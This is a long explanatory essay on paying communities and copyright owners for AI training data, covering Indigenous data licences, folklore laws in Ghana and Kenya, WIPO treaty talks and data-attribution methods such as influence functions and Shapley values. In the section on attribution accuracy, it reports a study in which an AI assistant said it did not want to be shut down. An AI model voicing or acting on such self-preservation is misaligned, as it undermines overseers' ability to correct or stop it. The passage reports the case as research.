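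Rajab and colleagues tested the idea on an isiXhosa speech dataset. Further training on this data improved existing speech recognisers' performance by up to 4.6 per cent. The data is therefore useful, but the plan also needs paying customers. The fund will never start to grow if companies can get similar recordings elsewhere for free. As with NOODL, whoever grants the licence is mainly responsible for enforcing it.

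### Why licences can't reach data already scraped

A licence gives permission to use data, and a company needs that permission only if something would otherwise stop it, such as copyright, a contract or the community having the only copies of the files.

If Maseno keeps 100 hours of Dholuo speech behind a login and makes every user accept its terms, a start-up that accepts the terms and then breaks them has probably breached a contract, even if copyright law would have allowed the use. If the start-up also passes the files to an American developer that never agreed to the terms, Maseno generally can't sue the developer for breach of contract. It would have to rely on copyright in the recordings. The developer would argue that training was fair use, and if that argument succeeded, the licence terms wouldn't matter.

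When a community's data is on the open web, the community often starts in the position Maseno reaches only after the leak, because whoever crawled the data has the files and has signed nothing. Te Hiku can put new terms on its archive today, but it can't make OpenAI accept them for audio used to train Whisper years ago. Copyright might still help the owners of those recordings, but they may be broadcasters or YouTube channels with no connection to Te Hiku.

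Individual speakers can also give permission that Te Hiku would refuse. Te Hiku points out that Google's terms of service let the company create new works from what people upload, possibly including AI models that it sells. A grandmother who posts a video of herself telling a story has probably accepted those terms. Her tribe might object, but it isn't a party to the agreement.

A community that has no rights to license can still state its wishes. The Passamaquoddy, an Indigenous people of northeastern North America, have attached labels to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 held in the Library of Congress. Kukutai explains that such labels set out a community's conditions for using its heritage but aren't legally enforceable. They can work well with a librarian who wants to respect those conditions, but are much less likely to affect a crawler that downloads billions of pages without human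 review.

These licences are therefore most useful to a community before it publishes its data. Running Wolf, the Native American AI ethicist, suggested to Context that communities could form data cooperatives, which would pay them for their data and speed up research.

### Whether restrictions hold small languages back

The most serious objection to these licences is that small languages need more data in circulation. According to Marivate, speech recognition exists for at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages, and regional language models serve only 20. Marivate supports community governance but acknowledges that it slows the work down because it takes time and trust. If every dataset requires a negotiation, many tools may never get built, and speakers who can't comfortably use English or French will lose the most.

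Many researchers on African languages relied on JW300, a collection of religious translations in more than 300 languages. The copyright owner's decision to withdraw it from public use had a major effect on their work, according to Okorie and Marivate. No African language community made that decision, but a community could do similar damage by withdrawing its own data.

Te Hiku recognises part of the danger, writing that fear of exploitation can stop people passing knowledge on within their own communities, and that data shouldn't sit like a relic in a museum. It also has a practical reason to make its tools widely available, because 84 per cent of its tribes' members live outside the far north, and some of them might welcome a version of Siri that speaks Māori.

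Te Hiku's main reply is that open data doesn't benefit everyone equally. In *Kaitiaki* (2025), Jones, Mahelona and colleagues, who all work for Te Hiku, argue that open data harms the development of Indigenous language tools. Te Hiku trained its models on eight chips in what Mahelona calls a "derelict" building, while Google has thousands of chips and an enormous customer base. If Te Hiku published its archive, Google could use it the next day. Google might then offer a free Māori recogniser, and Te Hiku would struggle to fund its own. Speakers would get a tool sooner but lose Te Hiku, which held back a model because it misspelled their dialect.

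Te Hiku built its recogniser with free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA but refuses to share its own data freely. These positions are consistent because Mozilla and NVIDIA chose to release their software, and Te Hiku asks for the same choice over its recordings.

Another reply is that good tools don't always need huge datasets. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that two researchers, Keegan and Eng, built a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings. Its word error rate was 6.78 per cent, which is good by industry standards, and the software can run offline on a local machine. But Te Hiku needed far more data for its speech recogniser, which has to handle thousands of voices rather than imitate one, and a general chatbot needs more still.

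How much a restriction harms speakers also depends on whom it excludes. NOODL leaves data open to developers in Africa, who are often the most interested in building for African languages, so it should do much less harm than a complete withdrawal like that of JW300. Te Hiku's approach is stricter, and it works partly because Te Hiku had public funding, its own engineers and thirty years of recordings. A village with 2,000 speakers and no broadcaster could easily copy the licence, but the licence alone would not give it a speech recogniser.

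## Legal protection of folklore, traditional knowledge and heritage

Several countries have passed statutes that give a state or a community rights over stories, songs and designs that copyright leaves free for anyone to use. These laws come closer than any others to letting a country charge for its culture. They can bind everyone who acts within the country's borders, including companies that never agreed to a community's licence.

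### Why copyright misses traditional material

Traditional knowledge is know-how that a community has developed and handed down, such as which bark treats a fever. Traditional cultural expressions, also called folklore, are the stories, songs, dances and designs through which a community expresses its culture. A web page can contain both, such as one retelling a tale that teaches children which berries are poisonous.

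A folk tale rarely has a known author, so there is usually no date of death from which to count the copyright term. If one person invented the tale, they probably died centuries ago and the copyright would have expired. A storyteller who adds new episodes may own the copyright in those additions, but not in the tale she inherited. Copyright protects traditional knowledge even less, because that knowledge consists largely of facts and methods, which copyright does not cover.

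The Berne Convention lets a country appoint an authority to act for the unknown author of an unpublished work. Its members added this rule in 1967 with folklore in mind, but hardly any country has used it. Countries that wanted to protect folklore mostly wrote their own rules.

### Ghana's folklore law and Paul Simon

Ghana's *Copyright Act, 2005* protects folklore against unauthorised reproduction, performance, adaptation and translation. The President holds these rights for the people, and they never expire. The definition of folklore, reproduced in WIPO's *Traditional Knowledge Laws*, covers works that Ghana's ethnic communities created and preserved, as well as works by unidentified Ghanaian authors. It specifically includes kente and adinkra cloth designs.

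In Ghana, commercial users of folklore must get permission from the National Folklore Board, and anyone who uses folklore outside its customary context must pay a fee, according to VoyagesAfriq's *National Folklore Board cautions against illegal use of Ghana’s folklore*. The Board said, for example, that an American television series had misused folklore by invoking Kweku Ananse, the trickster spider of Akan folk tales, as a spirit.

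Ghana has received royalties from a foreigner for its folklore at least once, from the American singer Paul Simon. His 1990 album *The Rhythm of the Saints* included a song based on "Yaa Amponsah", a Ghanaian tune first recorded in 1928. Simon contacted the copyright office in Accra to find out where the tune came from, according to Graphic Online's *Folklore, the dollar spinner we didn’t know*. He had attributed it to the musician Jacob Sam and his band, the Kumasi Trio. The government investigated and decided that the melody was folklore and therefore belonged to the state, according to The Conversation's *Ghana's copyright law for folklore hampers cultural growth*. Ghana's copyright law at the time gave the republic the rights in folklore "as if the Republic were the original creator".

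Ghana was paid in large part because Simon knew which tune he had borrowed, asked who owned it, and had an album whose sales could be counted. Ghana would have found it much harder to collect from a musician who ignored its letters. An AI company doesn't usually know which of the billions of pages in its training data contain Ghanaian folk tales, so it wouldn't know to contact Ghana's government even if it wanted to do as Simon did.

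The case also shows that a musician can lose money when the state claims a melody as folklore. If Sam composed the melody, he or his heirs should have received the money. If he instead recorded a tune that people already sang, it is less clear why the treasury had a better claim than the communities that had passed it down.

According to the music scholar John Collins, cited in The Conversation, Simon's use of the melody was part of the reason for the 2005 Act. The Conversation argues that the Act discourages Ghanaian artists from using their own heritage. Stephen Collins (2015) makes a related objection in his doctoral thesis, *The Commoditisation of Culture*. He thinks that protecting folklore through copyright treats it as a symbol of national identity that the state can own, and obscures its role as raw material for new work.

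This objection seems even stronger for AI. The Board can easily enforce the law against a start-up in Accra that trains a storytelling app on Ananse tales, but not against a company that trains on the same tales in Iowa. Unless Ghana can collect abroad, its law may cost local developers more than the foreign companies it was meant to charge.

### Community rights in Kenya and the Swakopmund Protocol

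Kenya's *Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act, 2016* gives the rights to communities instead of the head of state. Outsiders need a community's informed consent and a written agreement to exploit its songs or remedies commercially, and the agreement can give the community a share of the benefits. County governments keep registers, but a community keeps its rights even if it doesn't register. *Kenyan Reform on Traditional Knowledge and Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2019) called Kenya a regional leader in this field.

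Kenya's approach addresses the concern that the government might keep the money, but the user then has to find the right community and someone authorized to sign on its behalf. The Luo, for example, live in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, and the same Luo tale may be traditional in all three countries. A company that signed an agreement with elders in Kisumu might still face a claim from elders in Uganda.

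The African Regional Intellectual Property Organization (ARIPO), whose members are mostly English-speaking countries, has a regional treaty that lets communities claim a share of the benefits when others use their knowledge or folklore commercially. ARIPO adopted this treaty, the *Swakopmund Protocol on the Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Expressions of Folklore* (2010), after ten years of consultations, according to Sackey (2010), an ARIPO official. Nzegwu, in *The Swakopmund Protocol*, lists Ghana and Kenya among the nine countries that signed it in 2010, although a signature doesn't bind a country until it ratifies. The protocol took effect in May 2015.

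The protocol binds only African countries, and no leading AI company is based in one. It could govern how Kenya and Uganda treat each other's folklore, but it gives neither country a claim against a California company for what that company does in California.

### Charging for works in the public domain

Some countries charge for the use of works whose copyright has expired, whether or not the works count as folklore. Under this system, called *domaine public payant*, or paid public domain, anyone may use such a work, but commercial users pay a fee to the state or to a fund for artists. Argentina introduced such a fee in 1958 to support its national arts fund. A theatre in Buenos Aires could then owe the fee for staging a Shakespeare play.

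For a government that wants to charge AI companies, this has advantages over copyright. Nobody has to prove who wrote a text or when they died. The money also stays in the country, because the fund doesn't have to pass it on to foreign authors. A country with few living authors in a language could still charge for old poems in that language.

However, the fee makes old works more expensive for everyone, including schools and small publishers unless the law exempts them. An AI company could also avoid the fee more easily than a theatre, which has to perform where its audience lives.

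### The Vitruvian Man puzzle

Italy has tested how widely fees for using cultural heritage can apply. Its Cultural Heritage Code lets public museums charge for commercial reproductions of works in their collections, however old the works are. The Gallerie dell'Accademia in Venice holds Leonardo da Vinci's *Vitruvian Man*, the drawing of a man with outstretched limbs inside a circle and a square. Leonardo drew it in about 1490 and died in 1519, so it is not under copyright.

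The German toymaker Ravensburger put Leonardo da Vinci's *Vitruvian Man* on a jigsaw puzzle without asking. Italy's culture ministry and the museum that holds the drawing took legal action in November 2019, according to Center for Art Law's *Case Review* (2024). Three years later, the Court of Venice ordered Ravensburger to stop using the image commercially and set a penalty of €1,500 for each day of delay, according to Trevisan & Cuonzo's *Extraterritorial Application Of The Italian Cultural Heritage Code* (2023). The court wanted Ravensburger to pay the museum for puzzles sold both in Italy and abroad, according to COMMUNIA's *Regional court of Stuttgart rejects the extraterritoriality of the Italian cultural heritage code*.

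The court's reasoning has attracted criticism. Wolters Kluwer's *The puzzled tie of copyright, cultural heritage and public domain* describes it as an ambitious attempt to extend a person's rights over their name and image to a drawing. *Two Pieces of One Puzzle* (2025) objects that the court found the puzzle debased the work without explaining how. Italy also puts the drawing on its one-euro coin, so it is hard to see how a jigsaw degrades it.

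Ravensburger sued in Stuttgart and won in 2024. In June 2025 the Higher Regional Court largely upheld that decision and confirmed that Italy can't enforce its cultural heritage code outside Italy, according to COMMUNIA's *Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart confirms territoriality of Italian Cultural Heritage Code* (2025). Neither German court decided whether the code is compatible with EU law. Spielwarenmesse's *Ravensburger Wins Legal Battle* reported that Italy could still appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

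Italy had a much easier case than a country with a claim against an AI company would have. It owned the original drawing, could buy the jigsaw in a shop, and was suing a company from another EU country. Ghana can't point to an original copy of an Ananse story, and the story isn't visible in a chatbot's weights as the drawing was on the jigsaw's box. If Italy couldn't collect for a jigsaw in Germany, Ghana has little reason to expect an American court to order payment under Ghanaian law for AI training.

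The German ruling still left Italy free to enforce its code at home. A country could similarly try to charge for what a chatbot does for users inside its borders, such as retelling a protected story.

### Article 31 and the 2024 treaty

International law could in theory solve the problem of borders by making many countries recognise the same right. The wording of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples comes closest to such a right. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property in all of these. It calls on states to take effective measures to protect these rights.

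Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is about control and doesn't mention payment, although a people that can refuse permission can also ask for money in return for granting it. The article covers only Indigenous peoples, such as the Māori and the Mapuche, and it would be hard to argue that it applies to everyone who speaks Swahili. The declaration isn't a treaty, so Article 31 mostly helps people who are asking their own government for a new law.

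WIPO members adopted a patent treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge in May 2024, after almost 25 years of negotiation. If an invention is based on genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, the patent applicant must disclose the country they came from. If it is based on associated traditional knowledge, the applicant must name the people who supplied it. The treaty gives those people no right to payment and doesn't cover stories or songs. A separate agreement, the Nagoya Protocol, covers sharing the benefits from genetic resources.

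The treaty takes effect once 15 countries join. By July 2026 only Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru had joined, according to Open AIR (2026), a research network that studies innovation in Africa. Open AIR describes the United States as a staunch opponent.

AI could weaken the treaty even after it takes effect. Suppose a model trained on thousands of pages about herbal remedies suggests a compound from a Peruvian plant. The company that patents a drug based on the suggestion may not know which community's knowledge it drew on, and the treaty would let the company declare that it doesn't know the source. At an event beside the WIPO talks in September 2026, the law professor Margo Bagley warned that AI could speed up drug discovery from traditional medicine but make knowledge holders' contributions harder to trace (WHO, 2026).

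### The WIPO talks on cultural expressions

A second treaty, on cultural expressions, would matter more for text and speech. WIPO members have a draft, but so far it consists of competing proposals, with disputed words in brackets and, in some places, an option to delete the whole article. The proposals in WIPO's *The Protection of Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2025) differ widely in what they would offer a community whose stories anyone can hear or read.

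| Proposal for openly shared stories | What the community would get |
|---|---|
| Collective rights | A fair share of the benefits from their use, plus credit |
| Protection with exclusions | Nothing if the story is widely known outside the community or in the public domain |
| Protection in tiers | Encouragement for users to give credit and try to agree terms; for widely known stories, any user fee goes to a state fund |
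| National measures | Model contracts and voluntary codes |

Several of these proposals would give communities much stronger protection for secret or sacred material, including the right to refuse access, but this would help little once a story is in Common Crawl, a web archive used to train many AI models.

Parts of the draft could apply to AI training, although it doesn't mention AI. One definition of "use" covers research and development that leads to profit. Another also covers non-commercial research, so it might apply to a university in Kampala as well as to OpenAI. The examples of verbal expressions include "words", in brackets. If the final treaty kept that word, a community might argue that it had rights in some of its vocabulary, which copyright has never allowed. It would still have to show that the words were part of its traditional heritage and met the treaty's other conditions.

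Other parts would help AI companies. One proposed exception permits any use that copyright law would permit for an ordinary work. In a country where training on novels is fair use, training on folk tales would also be lawful. The members also disagree about whether companies whose past uses are continuing should have to make them comply within a reasonable period or be allowed to carry on. A company could argue that it stopped using the stories when it finished training the model, while a community would reply that the company uses them every time the model answers a question.

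A less noticed proposal would let Indigenous peoples enforce their rights without proving economic harm. This could make a big difference, because ANI in Delhi and the novelists who sued Meta both ran into trouble when they couldn't prove losses, and a village that has never sold its stories would find losses even harder to prove.

The talks have moved slowly. Namboodiri (2026) reports in *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled* that members agreed on no changes to the text at the March 2026 session, not even to remove the brackets around "Peoples" in "Indigenous Peoples". African countries complained that sessions for sharing information had used up negotiating time, while Germany, speaking for a group of developed countries, said those sessions had helped. Namboodiri writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that blames developed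 countries for the delay, but China, which has no obvious reason to share that view, also said there had been no substantive progress.

The United States and Japan proposed a questionnaire on countries' existing laws (IP-Watch, *WIPO IGC seeks progress on Traditional Knowledge, Cultural Expressions*, 2026). Evidence about how Ghana's and Kenya's laws work in practice would be useful but could take years to collect. The European Union wants any agreement to be non-binding (Council of the EU, 2025), which would leave communities about where Article 31 leaves them now.

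WIPO's *Draft Agenda* (2026) for the September session listed the same texts and no item on AI. WIPO members will decide in July 2027 whether to call a conference to conclude a treaty, continue negotiating, or both. *As climate and conflict collide, Indigenous leaders confront overlapping crises* (Paterson and Phillips, 2026) reports that AI was among the subjects for the UN's expert body on Indigenous rights in July 2026. WIPO's copyright committee has also discussed when AI training should require payment. None of these discussions has produced a rule that a community could use against a developer.

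### One folk tale, from the village to the model

Suppose an elder near Kumasi tells an Ananse story in Twi to a visiting American linguist. The linguist writes it down, translates it into English and publishes both versions. Her university in Ohio puts them online, a crawler copies the page, and a Californian company trains a chatbot on the copy in Iowa.

The elder has no copyright in the story he inherited. If the linguist recorded him, he may have rights in the recording, because a 1996 WIPO treaty protects performers of folklore in the countries that have joined it. But the company used the text, whose copyright probably belongs to the linguist or her publisher. Even if an American court decided that the training wasn't fair use, the village would get nothing unless the copyright owner chose to share the money or a contract required it.

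Ghana's folklore law covers the story, including its translation. Ghana would still have difficulty making a claim, because the crawler copied the page and the company trained the model in the United States. Its argument would be slightly better if the page had been on a server in Accra, because Ghana could then argue, as ANI did in India, that the copying began within the country.

Ghana's best argument would be that when the chatbot tells the story to a schoolgirl in Accra, the company is communicating an adaptation of Ghanaian folklore to the public in Ghana. On that basis, the Board could demand a fee without showing where the training took place. But enslaved people took Ananse stories to the Caribbean centuries ago, and Jamaicans have told their own versions ever since, so the company could say that its chatbot learned the story from a Jamaican children's book. Ghana would find this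 hard to disprove unless the chatbot reproduced distinctive details from the elder's version.

If Ghana won, the money would go to the state, not the village. If the story had come from a Luo elder in Kenya, his community could make the claim itself, but it would face the same obstacles abroad.

A future treaty might not help either. One proposal could exclude the story as "widely known" because it is famous in Jamaica. Another would give the community a fair share of the benefits, but somebody would have to work out what that share was. If the story came to 2,000 tokens in a corpus of 30 trillion, and a $1 billion fund were divided equally among all the tokens, the community would receive about seven cents.

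## Tracing a model's value to its training data

Paying the same rate for every token, as in the calculation that gave the Ananse story seven cents, values a token of spam as highly as a token of the story. It seems fairer to pay for what each text contributed to the model. Researchers can estimate this in several ways, but the estimates are much less precise than royalty payments would require.

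### Presence, influence and value

Suppose a Kenyan newspaper publishes an article about farming tilapia, and a chatbot later gives a customer good advice about tilapia ponds. The newspaper could ask whether its article was in the training corpus, whether the article influenced that answer, or how much it added to the value of the model as a whole. If fifty other pages give the same advice, the article may have been in the corpus without affecting the answer. It may also have influenced answers on other subjects, for example by helping the model learn how Kenyans write about prices.

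The newspaper's share of revenue can be based only on the value its article added to the whole model. Proof that the article was in the corpus would help in a copyright case, and ANI's case in Delhi was weaker without such proof, but it doesn't show what the article was worth. The article's influence on one answer would count towards a royalty only after someone had measured it and added up such effects across all the answers customers paid for.

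Presence in the training data is the easiest of these to check if the corpus is open. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase without reading the whole corpus. For the largest OLMo model, which has 32 billion parameters, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

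Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool also misses reworded text because it looks for exact words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool was much worse than a rival method at finding the original. It also wouldn't connect English advice about tilapia with a Swahili article from which the model learned the same thing.

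### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

The most direct way to measure a text's contribution is to train the model again without it and see how much worse the new model does. If v is the model's score on some exam, the leave-one-out value of contributor i is:

v(everyone) − v(everyone except i)

Testing how much each contributor's data adds to a model takes one extra training run per contributor. If a frontier model cost $100 million to train, a figure chosen for illustration, testing 20 contributors would cost $2 billion. For a single article, the result would also be mostly noise, because two models trained on identical data still differ if they start from different random numbers or process the data in a different order.

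Influence functions try to predict the result without retraining. They give each document a weight, which is 1 if the document is in the corpus and 0 if it isn't. They then work out how the model's error on a question would respond to a tiny change in that weight, and extend the line to zero:

predicted change in error from removing document i = −∂f/∂wᵢ

Here f is the error and wᵢ is the document's weight. If increasing the tilapia article's weight by 1 per cent would lower the error by 0.0002, then removing the article, a 100 per cent decrease, should raise the error by 0.02. This estimate is accurate only if the true relationship between weight and error is close to a straight line.

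The difficult part is finding the slope, since the weight affects every later step of training. Many methods look only at the finished model and use an approximation:

effect of document d on the error for question q ≈ −∇L(q) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

The gradient ∇L(d) measures how much the model's error on the document changes with each parameter, and ∇L(q) measures the same for the question. If reducing either error would move the parameters in the same direction, the document probably helped the model answer the question. H describes how these gradients change as the parameters change. For a model with a billion parameters, H would be a table with a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it too.

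*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the slope exactly by working backwards through every step of training. The calculation costs three to five times as much as training the model and has to be repeated for each question. For a $100 million model, tracing one answer about tilapia would cost at least $300 million.

Some of this computation can be avoided. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that slopes can be added together, so one backward pass can handle a combination of many questions. The paper uses this to make estimates for many separate answers with less computation, and tests the method on a language model with 92 million parameters. A payment scheme mostly needs the average over a large exam, which a single pass could cover. Computation may therefore be a smaller obstacle to royalties than accuracy.

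### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out has a problem that better computers wouldn't fix. Suppose a company can train on English, Spanish and Portuguese, and a model's score depends on which languages it includes. These scores are invented:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 80 |
| Spanish | 30 |
| Portuguese | 25 |
| English and Spanish | 90 |
| English and Portuguese | 88 |
| Spanish and Portuguese | 40 |
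| All three | 95 |

Removing English from the full model lowers the score from 95 to 40, so its leave-one-out value is 55. Spanish gets 7 and Portuguese gets 5. The three values add up to 67, which leaves 28 of the 95 points unassigned.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, deals with this by imagining that the contributors join one at a time. It credits each with the points it adds on joining, and then takes the average over every possible order. For n contributors, the formula is:

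φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

With three languages there are six orders:

| Order of joining | English adds | Spanish adds | Portuguese adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, Portuguese | 80 | 10 | 5 |
| English, Portuguese, Spanish | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Spanish, English, Portuguese | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Spanish, Portuguese, English | 55 | 30 | 10 |
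| Portuguese, English, Spanish | 63 | 7 | 25 |
| Portuguese, Spanish, English | 55 | 15 | 25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 65.5 | 16.5 | 13 |

The averages add up to 95. The 28 points missing under leave-one-out were for things the model could learn from more than one language. In this example, any of the three languages could supply 12 points, such as those for knowing that Paris is in France. Either English or Spanish could supply another 8, either English or Portuguese another 5, and either Spanish or Portuguese another 3. No language gets credit for these points under leave-one-out, because whichever language the company removes, another still supplies them.

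The Shapley value divides each overlap equally between the languages that could have supplied it. Spanish gets the 7 points that only it can supply, half of the 8 it shares with English, half of the 3 it shares with Portuguese, and a third of the 12 that all three share, which makes 16.5. Scaling up the leave-one-out values to fill the gap would give English 82 per cent of the money, compared with 69 per cent under the Shapley value, because English has the most points that no other language can supply.

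Economists like the Shapley value because it is the only rule that divides the whole total, gives equal contributors equal shares, gives nothing to those who add nothing, and gives consistent results when several exams are added together. But it can divide only what the scores measure, which is exam performance rather than revenue. Suppose customers would pay nothing for a model that scored below 90 and $100 million for any that scored 90 or more. English with Spanish reaches 90, while English with Portuguese stops at 88. English and Spanish would then get $50 million each and Portuguese would get nothing, although the models and their exam results have not changed.

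The Shapley value is also far more expensive than leave-one-out, because it requires training a model on every combination of contributors' data. Three languages require seven models, and twenty contributors require more than a million, which would cost about $105 trillion at $100 million each. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a common shortcut of adding contributors' data in a random sample of the possible orders, and stopping in each order once further additions make almost no difference. This still requires training a great many models.

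### Estimating Shapley values during training

A cheaper approach is to keep accounts while the model trains. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, call theirs In-Run Data Shapley. Each training step uses a small batch of documents and changes the model only slightly, so it is fairly easy to estimate how much each document in the batch helped with the exam. In the simplest version, a document's credit is:

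the sum, over the steps that use it, of η × ∇L(exam) · ∇L(document)

The learning rate η sets how far the parameters move in each step. A document gains credit when training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also reduces errors on the exam, and loses credit when the move increases those errors.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a large open corpus. The simple version of the method took hardly longer than ordinary training. A more accurate version, which also accounts for how documents in the same batch affect one another, took about twice as long. The method gave negative values to around 16 per cent of the corpus. When they removed those texts and trained again, the model needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same error. This is good evidence that the method can identify bad data in bulk,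 but it doesn't show that the credit for any one document is right.

The same experiments showed influence without copying. When a test text shared only a topic with a training text, the training text still ranked around 142nd out of some 320,000 by estimated contribution. A search based on shared words ranked it around 20,900th. Wang's team concludes that owners should sometimes be paid even if the output doesn't resemble their work.

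In-Run Data Shapley measures something slightly different from the table of languages, though. Its scores reflect what each document added to the model at that point in training, not how training would have gone if a whole language had been missing from the start. If Spanish text arrives after the model has learned a lot of English, its score doesn't include what it could have added to an untrained model.

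*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method also has to run during training, with the exam already chosen. Nobody can use it in full on a finished model if the company didn't save the intermediate versions. The original method assumed a simpler training procedure than Adam, the one developers normally use. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam.

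### How well the estimates match retraining

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended influence functions to large language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. The most influential text they found was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its human crew to stay, although the scene shared few words with the assistant's reply. The researchers could search only a fraction of the corpus, so they may have missed more influential texts. They also warned that influence functions are a poor guide to what would happen if the training data changed.

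*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched a whole corpus of 160 billion tokens for the texts that most influenced the factual answers of a model with 8 billion parameters. Those texts often didn't state the fact. Some only made a certain kind of answer or a common name more likely. An ordinary word search was better at finding pages that contained the fact. If a chatbot says which country a college is in, a royalty based on influence might therefore go to pages that never mention the college.

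Retraining the model to check their estimates would have cost too much, so Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each influential text and measured whether the answer became more likely. That same year, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested.

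More recent work has compared estimates with actual retraining, but on smaller models. Apart from Ilyas and Engstrom's, the main tests are in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026). They report rank correlations, where 1 means the estimates put the effects in exactly the right order and 0 means they do no better than chance.

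| Test | Model | Training covered | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning, with a random 1% of the data removed | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 | Further training on Wikipedia text | 0.73–0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B | Fine-tuning | 0.28–0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million parameters | Short stretches of 100 steps | 0.86–0.99 |
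| Lee and colleagues | 86 million parameters | A complete run from scratch | 0.17–0.22 |

The 0.97 is high, but it comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on a small dataset. It is weak evidence about the original training, where a model learns its languages. The only test in the table that covers a complete training run did little better than chance. A finding by Deng and colleagues may partly explain this: small errors build up during training, and the estimates get worse with more steps and with larger steps. A frontier model trains for far longer than any model in the table.

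The effect of removing a random 1 per cent of the data is also easier to predict than the effect of removing everything a newspaper or a country supplied. Even Ilyas and Engstrom's estimates became less accurate as they increased the share of data removed, up to 20 per cent.

Lee and colleagues show that adding up the estimated effects of individual training examples can badly underestimate their combined effect. They taught a model arithmetic using web text and four kinds of maths text, one of which was worked examples. The worked examples' average score was close to zero, because some seemed to help and others to harm. But when they deleted all the worked examples from a stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems. When they deleted the same amount of text at random, it solved 148. A payment based on the sum of the individual scores would have paid almost nothing for the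 most important data in the experiment.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, and adds that removing data, changing its weight and replacing it are different questions. For a country's claim, replacement may be the most realistic, since a company that lost access to Kenyan newspapers would probably buy Ugandan ones. Kenya's newspapers would then be worth much less than if the company had to train without a substitute.

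### Royalties by Shapley share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose using Shapley values to pay copyright owners. Jiachen Wang, who led the work on In-Run Data Shapley, is also the lead author here. For each piece of content a customer generates, the scheme asks how likely a model trained on each combination of owners' data would have been to produce it. The score of a combination S is:

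v(S) = log p_S(content)

The company then divides the money it sets aside for owners in proportion to their Shapley values, counting negative values as zero. It could do the calculation for a sample of customers' requests and apply the average to all its revenue.

The researchers tested this on a language model with 410 million parameters. After training it on general web pages, they fine-tuned it on different combinations of five collections, including medical abstracts, Wikipedia and the proceedings of the European Parliament. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, as it should. The parliamentary proceedings had a negative value, probably because much of the text wasn't in English.

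In a test with images, the scheme gave the owners nearly equal shares when the generated logo belonged to a company whose designs weren't in any of their collections. Wang and colleagues see this as reassuring because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But if none of the owners contributed much, it isn't clear why they should split the usual sum.

The company also has to decide how much to set aside. The proposal suggests treating the developer as another contributor, without whom the data earns nothing. In the example of the three languages, the developer would get 56 per cent and the languages would share the other 44 per cent. Out of $100 in revenue, Spanish would get about $7.65. The developer's share is large because it is assumed to be irreplaceable. If several developers could have trained an equally good model, the same method would give each of them less.

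Some companies already sell attribution. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) cites the attribution company Sureel and the Swedish collecting society STIM among those promoting attribution as a basis for payment. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another company, ProRata.ai, as offering attribution together with AI-powered search. Attribution can be easier for a search product, because the company can record which articles the product looked up for an answer and pay for those. This method doesn't require tracing what the model learned in training, so it doesn't pay for that learning.

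### A test of royalties for musicians

Whether attribution is good enough for royalties depends partly on how much musicians dislike unpredictable income. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work out when a royalty is better than a fixed fee. They suggest a royalty rate of I/α, where I is roughly how much a musician's true contribution rises when the estimated contribution rises by 1, and α measures how much the musician dislikes risk. If I is 0.05 and α is 2, the royalty rate is 2.5 per cent, and most of the pay should come as a fixed fee.

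One study fine-tuned a music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained 22 more versions, each leaving out one artist. It compared the measured effect of removing each artist with the estimates from two attribution methods. The estimates were precise enough to justify paying mainly by royalty for at most one of the 22 artists. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and written music, they were not precise enough for any artist. To get halfway to the benefits of perfect attribution, the signal would have to be 25 to 40 times as strong relative to the noise.

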